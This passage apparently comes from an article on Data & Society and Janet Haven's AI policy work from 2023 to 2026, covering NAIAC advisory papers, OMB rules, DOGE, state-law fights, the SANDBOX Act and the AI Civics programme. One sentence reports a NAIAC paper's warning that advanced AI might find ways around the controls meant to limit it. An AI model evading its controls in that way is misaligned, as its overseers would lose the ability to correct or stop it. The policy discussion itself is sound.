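Two months before the forum, NAIAC had addressed the same dispute in *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023), which is two sentences long. The first, that arguments about existential risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks", is close to what Haven told the Senate. In the second, NAIAC warns against letting such arguments crowd out AI's benefits, which was not a theme of her statement.

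The committee also published a longer paper, *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023), which took catastrophic risk more seriously. It drew on a public hearing that NAIAC's AI Futures working group held on 3 August. The speakers were Bengio, Russell and Francesca Rossi of IBM, according to NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024). The paper warned that increasingly sophisticated AI might find ways around the controls meant to limit it. It also discussed bioweapons, cyberattacks and the possibility of a superintelligent AI acting against human values. The experts' suggestions included safety standards for high-risk products, "kill switches", and classified research into loss of control.

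The paper noted that experts disagreed about whether the long-term risks were existential and how likely they were. It also listed bias, surveillance and job losses as risks that had already materialised. NIST classes both October papers as non-decisional, so neither was a formal recommendation to the president.

Haven belonged to the committee when it issued the two statements, but nothing shows that she helped write either. The two-sentence statement names no authors and records no vote. An archived membership page, NAIAC (2025), lists six people in the AI Futures group. Haven is not among them, but the list dates from more than a year after the statements. In autumn 2023 she was co-chairing the group on rights-respecting AI. The resemblance between the two-sentence statement and her own views is weak evidence that she influenced it.

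### The committee's advice on AI safety

Haven's role in the committee's next paper on the subject is much clearer. On 5 March 2024, NAIAC heard fifteen experts in two panels on AI safety. According to the agenda (NAIAC, 2024), Haven gave the opening remarks and moderated the first panel, on what safety tests should look for. Tamara Kneese, who directed Data & Society's Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab, spoke on the second panel.

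NAIAC's *AI Safety* (May 2024) names Haven as one of six contributors from her working group. Three of the others worked for Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce. A quorum of the committee reviewed and approved the text, so it is stronger evidence of the committee's position than the October papers.

The committee described AI safety as sociotechnical, a view Haven had long held. A model can do harm through a technical error, as when a self-driving car fails to recognise a pedestrian with darker skin, or while working as designed, as when it writes convincing messages for a fraudster. The committee compared AI with bridges and nuclear power stations, where organisational failures have contributed to disasters.

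It also reported that 86% of evaluations of generative AI tested what a system could do, rather than how people interact with it or how it affects society. The figure came from a 2023 study by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which the computer scientist William Isaac of DeepMind also cited to the committee. It is good evidence of an imbalance, but it does not measure the quality or cost of the evaluations. It also does not mean that 86% of the work concerned catastrophe, because many capability tests are ordinary, such as checking whether a model can answer questions correctly. The same paper reported that safety made up only 2% of AI research worldwide, so researchers may have been neglecting both kinds of risk.

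The committee judged the evidence on catastrophic risk "for now, largely speculative". It attributed this assessment to two speakers, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Blueprint co-author Suresh Venkatasubramanian. Bengio and Russell, who had briefed the committee the previous August, were not on the March panels. The choice of speakers may have affected the wording, although the panels included people from OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

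NAIAC addressed its main recommendation to the US AI Safety Institute, which NIST had launched in November 2023. NAIAC said the institute should cover near-term and long-term risks, simple automated decision systems as well as the most advanced models, and both technical failures and effects on society. The committee also asked for federal money for safety research, particularly for the neglected sociotechnical methods.

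This advice had much in common with Haven's Senate statement, including calls for empirical research, impact assessments and public participation. But Haven had told senators to concentrate on urgent present harms, while the committee warned against emphasising any one kind of risk at the expense of others and explicitly included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The committee did not repeat her argument that alignment leaves out the question of whose values a system serves, and said only that alignment was difficult to measure. Its recommendations also left out her option of not using AI. Haven helped to write the text, a compromise that people more worried about catastrophe could also have accepted.

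The institute later lost the broad remit that NAIAC had recommended. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new centre was to concentrate on demonstrable risks to national security, such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It kept some of the capability testing that Bourgon had wanted, but it was to work with companies through voluntary agreements and had no power to halt a dangerous system. Its stated priorities did not include discrimination or unfair decisions about benefits, the kinds of harm Haven had put first.

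## Opposition to federal policy and the turn to public education, 2025–2026

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed an order that made it US policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's dominance in AI and called for an AI Action Plan. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) reproduces the White House's summary of both steps on its *Request for Information* page. Data & Society, which had spent the previous two years asking officials to strengthen rules they already favoured, now had to defend those rules against an administration that saw many of them as obstacles.

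### What survived of the OMB memo

In April 2025 OMB replaced its 2024 memo with M-25-21, which merged rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into a single category, "high-impact AI". AI still qualifies if its output serves as a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety, and OMB again listed uses that agencies must presume to qualify. Agencies must still test these systems before use, write an impact assessment, monitor the results, train staff, keep a human in charge and offer a way to appeal.

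OMB dropped several duties that had come from the Blueprint. The memo no longer specifically requires agencies to look for algorithmic discrimination, tell people that AI contributed to a decision against them, or let people opt out in favour of a human. Chief AI officers can still waive safeguards on the same two grounds, and small pilot projects are exempt.

An immigration agency that uses a detention risk score might therefore still have to test it and assess its impact. But it would not have to check whether the score was less accurate for people of one national origin, or tell a detained person that software was involved in the decision. More of the 2024 memo survived than the revocation of Biden's order would suggest, but the surviving requirements will have no practical effect until agencies apply them.

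Haven's time on NAIAC also ended that year, so she lost her formal route to the executive branch. She had chaired the committee's working group on rights, trust and safety, according to Data & Society. Congress created the committee, so Trump did not abolish it when he revoked Biden's order, but NIST now keeps its papers and membership list as an archive.

### The statement to the House Oversight Committee

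For the House Oversight Committee's hearing in June 2025, Marwick and Chen (2025), in *Data & Society Statement for the Record*, made three points:

- The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, had broken federal law by gaining access to sensitive personal data.
- A rush to use untested AI would damage public services and leave people with no recourse.
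- The committee should make agencies follow procurement law and good practice when they develop and introduce AI.

Marwick and Chen gave the most detail about DOGE. Federal agencies hold more than 300 types of data about people, including tax returns, medical records and bank account numbers, and the law keeps much of it separate. Marwick and Chen argued that this separation also keeps the data accurate. People report gambling debts or illegal income to the tax authority because they don't expect other agencies to see this information. They added that a combined database would tempt thieves and let officials search for any critic's misdeeds. They also reported that DOGE employees had put personal data into large language models, which may have been trained on it.

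DOGE claimed to be exempt from public records laws, so Marwick and Chen had to rely largely on press reports and the allegations in fourteen lawsuits. They overstated the law when they wrote that the Privacy Act of 1974 "expressly prohibited" combining information that different agencies had collected in different contexts. But they also quoted a newspaper's description of how agencies can share data lawfully, with public notices and written matching agreements. The dispute was whether DOGE had followed such procedures and whether its staff needed the records.

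The Trump administration defended DOGE's access to federal data. Trump's March 2025 order on data sharing presented "information silos" as a cause of waste, fraud and abuse, and government lawyers argued in court that DOGE needed access to modernise old systems and detect fraud. Early rulings were mixed. On 6 June, the day after the date on the institute's statement, the Supreme Court allowed DOGE staff at the Social Security Administration to see its records while a lawsuit continued. Three days later, a federal judge in New York found that the government's personnel office had probably broken the Privacy Act by giving DOGE access. Neither ruling was a final judgment, and Marwick and Chen expressed more certainty than either court did.

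On the second point, Data & Society said that agencies were already using AI to fire civil servants and deny essential benefits, and called this "technocratic austerity cloaked in the rhetoric of progress". This differed sharply from the translator's role it had advertised in 2020. On the third point, it asked Congress to enforce existing rules, which was closer to its older work.

### State laws and the AI Action Plan

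State laws mattered more as federal safeguards weakened, and in spring 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to suspend them by adding a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to the budget bill. Chen and Oduro (2025), in *There's No Reason to Ban State AI Regulation*, warned that it would stop states from preventing discrimination in government programmes, regulating the algorithms landlords use to set rents, and acting against AI-generated intimate images made without consent. They also thought the moratorium would hold back innovation and give large technology companies more market power.

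The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes the institute alongside the Teamsters union, the Institute for Family Studies and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei objected more narrowly that ten years was far too long when AI was advancing so quickly, and he feared that the country would have neither state rules nor a national policy. In July the Senate rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Because the moratorium had so many opponents, the vote is weak evidence of any one opponent's influence.

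Companies reasonably object to following different rules in each state. The administration later argued that a patchwork of state laws would hurt the United States in its competition with China. A strong federal law might satisfy both sides, and Haven had long wanted Congress to pass one. But the moratorium would have removed state protections without replacing them with a federal law.

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July. In it, the administration proposed to withhold AI-related federal funding from states with "burdensome" AI regulations, but said states could still pass "prudent laws". It also told the Federal Trade Commission to revisit investigations that might unduly burden AI innovation. On the same day, Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in government purchasing and another to speed up permits for data centres.

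Maia Woluchem, who directs Data & Society's Trustworthy Infrastructures team, gave her first reactions that day in *Considering Trump's AI Plan and the Future It Portends* (Hendrix, 2025). Her team had been studying Pennsylvania, where politicians were promoting data centres as a source of jobs. She worried that the push for speed would remove scrutiny of companies and leave city councils and counties to deal with the consequences. She said residents might get construction work, but also higher energy prices and pressure on their water supply, while most of the profit went to technology companies. Woluchem was describing her team's concerns in an interview, so her remarks are weaker evidence of the institute's position than its brief on state laws.

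After the moratorium failed, Trump issued an order in December 2025 creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and telling the Commerce Department to explore withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Lennett reports in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* that governors, members of both parties and civil society groups objected, and that many questioned the order's legal basis. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) suggests that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states passing AI regulation, but finds no dramatic fall in the total number of laws.

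### The sandbox bill and Haven's own writing

On 10 September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, also proposed to loosen federal rules. His SANDBOX Act would create a regulatory sandbox, which would let companies try out products without following some of the usual rules. Hendrix and Lennett (2025) explain in *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations* that AI developers would apply for waivers through OSTP, which had published the Blueprint.

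Public Citizen, a consumer group opposed to the bill, describes the proposed waivers in *SANDBOX Act Puts Public Safety on the Chopping Block*. A company could ask to be excused from any federal regulation that touches its AI product. If the responsible agency did not act within 90 days, the company would automatically get the waiver for up to two years. With extensions, a waiver could last ten years, according to Legisletter's bill summary, *S. 2750*. OSTP could also override the head of an agency, Insurance Journal reports in *US Senator Cruz Proposes AI 'Sandbox' to Ease Regulations on Tech Companies* (2025).

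The legal publication Lawfare expected the bill to affect everything from credit decisions to self-driving cars. If a regulation required lenders to give rejected applicants a reason, a lender that wanted to try an AI model whose decisions it could not explain could apply for a waiver. If an understaffed regulator missed the deadline, the waiver would take effect and applicants would lose their right to a reason under that regulation. The OMB memos also allow waivers, but an official must approve each one.

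Cruz described his approach as "light-touch". In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, he said the bill would simplify regulation while preserving accountability. White's *US senator aims to advance US AI leadership with sandbox* reports that he also presented it as a way to keep the United States ahead in AI. There is a good argument for some kind of sandbox. A safety rule written for human drivers may keep a safer automated car off the road, and a limited trial could show whether the rule should change.

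Haven opposed the bill in *Ted Cruz's AI Sandbox Enables Dangerous Self-Regulation, Not Innovation*. The charge of self-regulation in her title is most convincing against the 90-day rule, which could let a company set aside a safeguard without any agency agreeing that this was safe. It is less convincing against sandboxes in general. Data & Society had itself asked OMB to require testing in realistic conditions, and a small trial that the regulator could stop, with published results, would be one way to do that. As of May 2026, Legisletter's summary lists no action on the bill after its referral to Cruz's committee on the day he introduced it.

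Haven also wrote *AI's Alarming Trend Toward Illiberalism* with Ami Fields-Meyer, who had signed the text that launched the Blueprint. In *Tech policy that actually serves the people*, Fields-Meyer describes working in the White House from 2021 to 2024, including as a senior policy adviser to Vice President Kamala Harris. Haven and Fields-Meyer's essay is, as its title indicates, about AI and liberal democracy, a broader subject than the safeguards for particular systems that had occupied much of Haven's work on NAIAC. Marwick and Chen had raised a similar concern, warning that officials could use a combined federal database against their critics.

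### From AI literacy to AI Civics

In autumn 2025 the institute and the New York Public Library held a series of public events called Understanding AI. Audience members were anxious about AI, and even those who used it worried about its hidden harms. Many wanted to know how they could act together to influence it. People who attend such events are probably more interested in AI than most, so their comments are more useful for deciding what a public education programme should teach than for estimating how many people want one.

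Data & Society responded in February 2026 by introducing AI Civics as an alternative to the "AI literacy" that employers and schools were promoting. *Building Civic Strength for an AI Era* (2026), published by Data & Society, argues that literacy courses mainly teach people to use AI, but that they also need to know how to influence the institutions that introduce it. If a school district buys an AI tutor, for instance, a literacy course might teach pupils to write good prompts and check the answers, while a civics course would teach parents who approves the contract, when parents can object, and what conditions the district could put on the seller.

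The essay also draws on research on Black workers in Atlanta by the institute's Anuli Akanegbu, who found that government and industry had failed to define AI literacy or say which skills workers needed. She called this "strategic abstraction" because it made unemployment look like the fault of workers who had not trained enough. Her criticism of vague job training is fair, but parents who know nothing about how an AI tutor makes mistakes will struggle to question a school board about it. The institute seems to accept this, since it plans workshops and webinars that "complement" literacy teaching.

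The programme formally began on 12 May 2026. Data & Society (2026) announced $2 million from Humanity AI, a group of philanthropic funders that plans to spend $500 million over five years. Meg Young, who had helped with the House statement, leads the programme. The first partner is the Digital Public Library of America, which works with libraries across the country. The institute hopes to add labour organisations, faith groups and educational communities, and will publish the teaching materials online for anyone to use.

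Haven said at the launch that AI's role "depends on the choices we make as a society", and that the institute wanted to help communities build "civic muscle". In 2023 she had asked the Senate to give the public a part in deciding what AI should be used for. AI Civics is meant to prepare people to take part in such decisions, whether or not Congress requires companies to consult them.

The plan is ambitious for its budget. Data & Society described a two-year programme to lay the groundwork for a national coalition, which works out at about $1 million a year if the grant has to cover all of it. The February essay invited partners to work with the institute through 2029, so the later years may need more money. In May 2026 the programme's web page, *AI Civics*, listed aims and a partner but no results, as expected so soon after the launch. Showing that the programme works would take more than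 attendance figures, such as a school contract or a city policy that changed because people had used what they learned.

### Whether local action can make up for weak federal rules

Cities acted on rent-setting software before most states did. The software recommends rents to landlords using data that can include competing landlords' confidential figures, and officials have accused its makers of helping landlords raise rents together. By spring 2025 San Francisco, San Jose, Philadelphia and Providence had restricted or banned such tools, according to the business news site PYMNTS, and Jersey City had followed. New York State passed a law against algorithmic rent collusion that October, California passed a broader one, and nineteen states were considering bills, Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

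Local rules can therefore become established and may encourage states to act. But the US Department of Justice had sued the software company RealPage in 2024, so the cities did not act alone. Marketplace's *Cities take the lead in battling rent-setting algorithms* (2025) reports that RealPage also sued Berkeley over its ban. A small city may not be able to afford many such cases. The moratorium could also have blocked the local bans along with the state laws if Congress had passed it.

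Policing Project's *Unpacking the New Federal AI Policy* points out that both Trump's December order and the legislative framework that followed in March 2026 leave states free to regulate their own use of AI. Local rules for police software, school contracts and library systems should therefore be safer from federal challenge than rules for private companies. AI Civics prepares people to influence decisions of this kind.

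Data centres are harder for a town to control. Ryan Gerety of the Athena Coalition, who took part in the same interview as Woluchem, said many local officials badly need the tax revenue and construction jobs and mostly lack the leverage to make companies pay for new power lines or renewable energy. Residents who understand the permit process can bargain better, but a company can still take its project to a town that asks for less.

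Local action can protect people from some uses of AI and may build support for national rules, but it cannot replace them. A city council cannot make a federal agency check its detention software for bias or stop one agency from passing tax records to another, and it lacks the expertise to test an advanced model for dangerous capabilities before its release.

Data & Society has continued to work on national policy alongside AI Civics. In October 2026, Data & Society and the Roosevelt Institute (2026), a progressive think tank, named three residents who will study how public policy should shape investment in generative AI: Advait Arun of the Center for Public Enterprise, Danica Yu of the Ford Foundation and Matthew Scherer of the Open Markets Institute.
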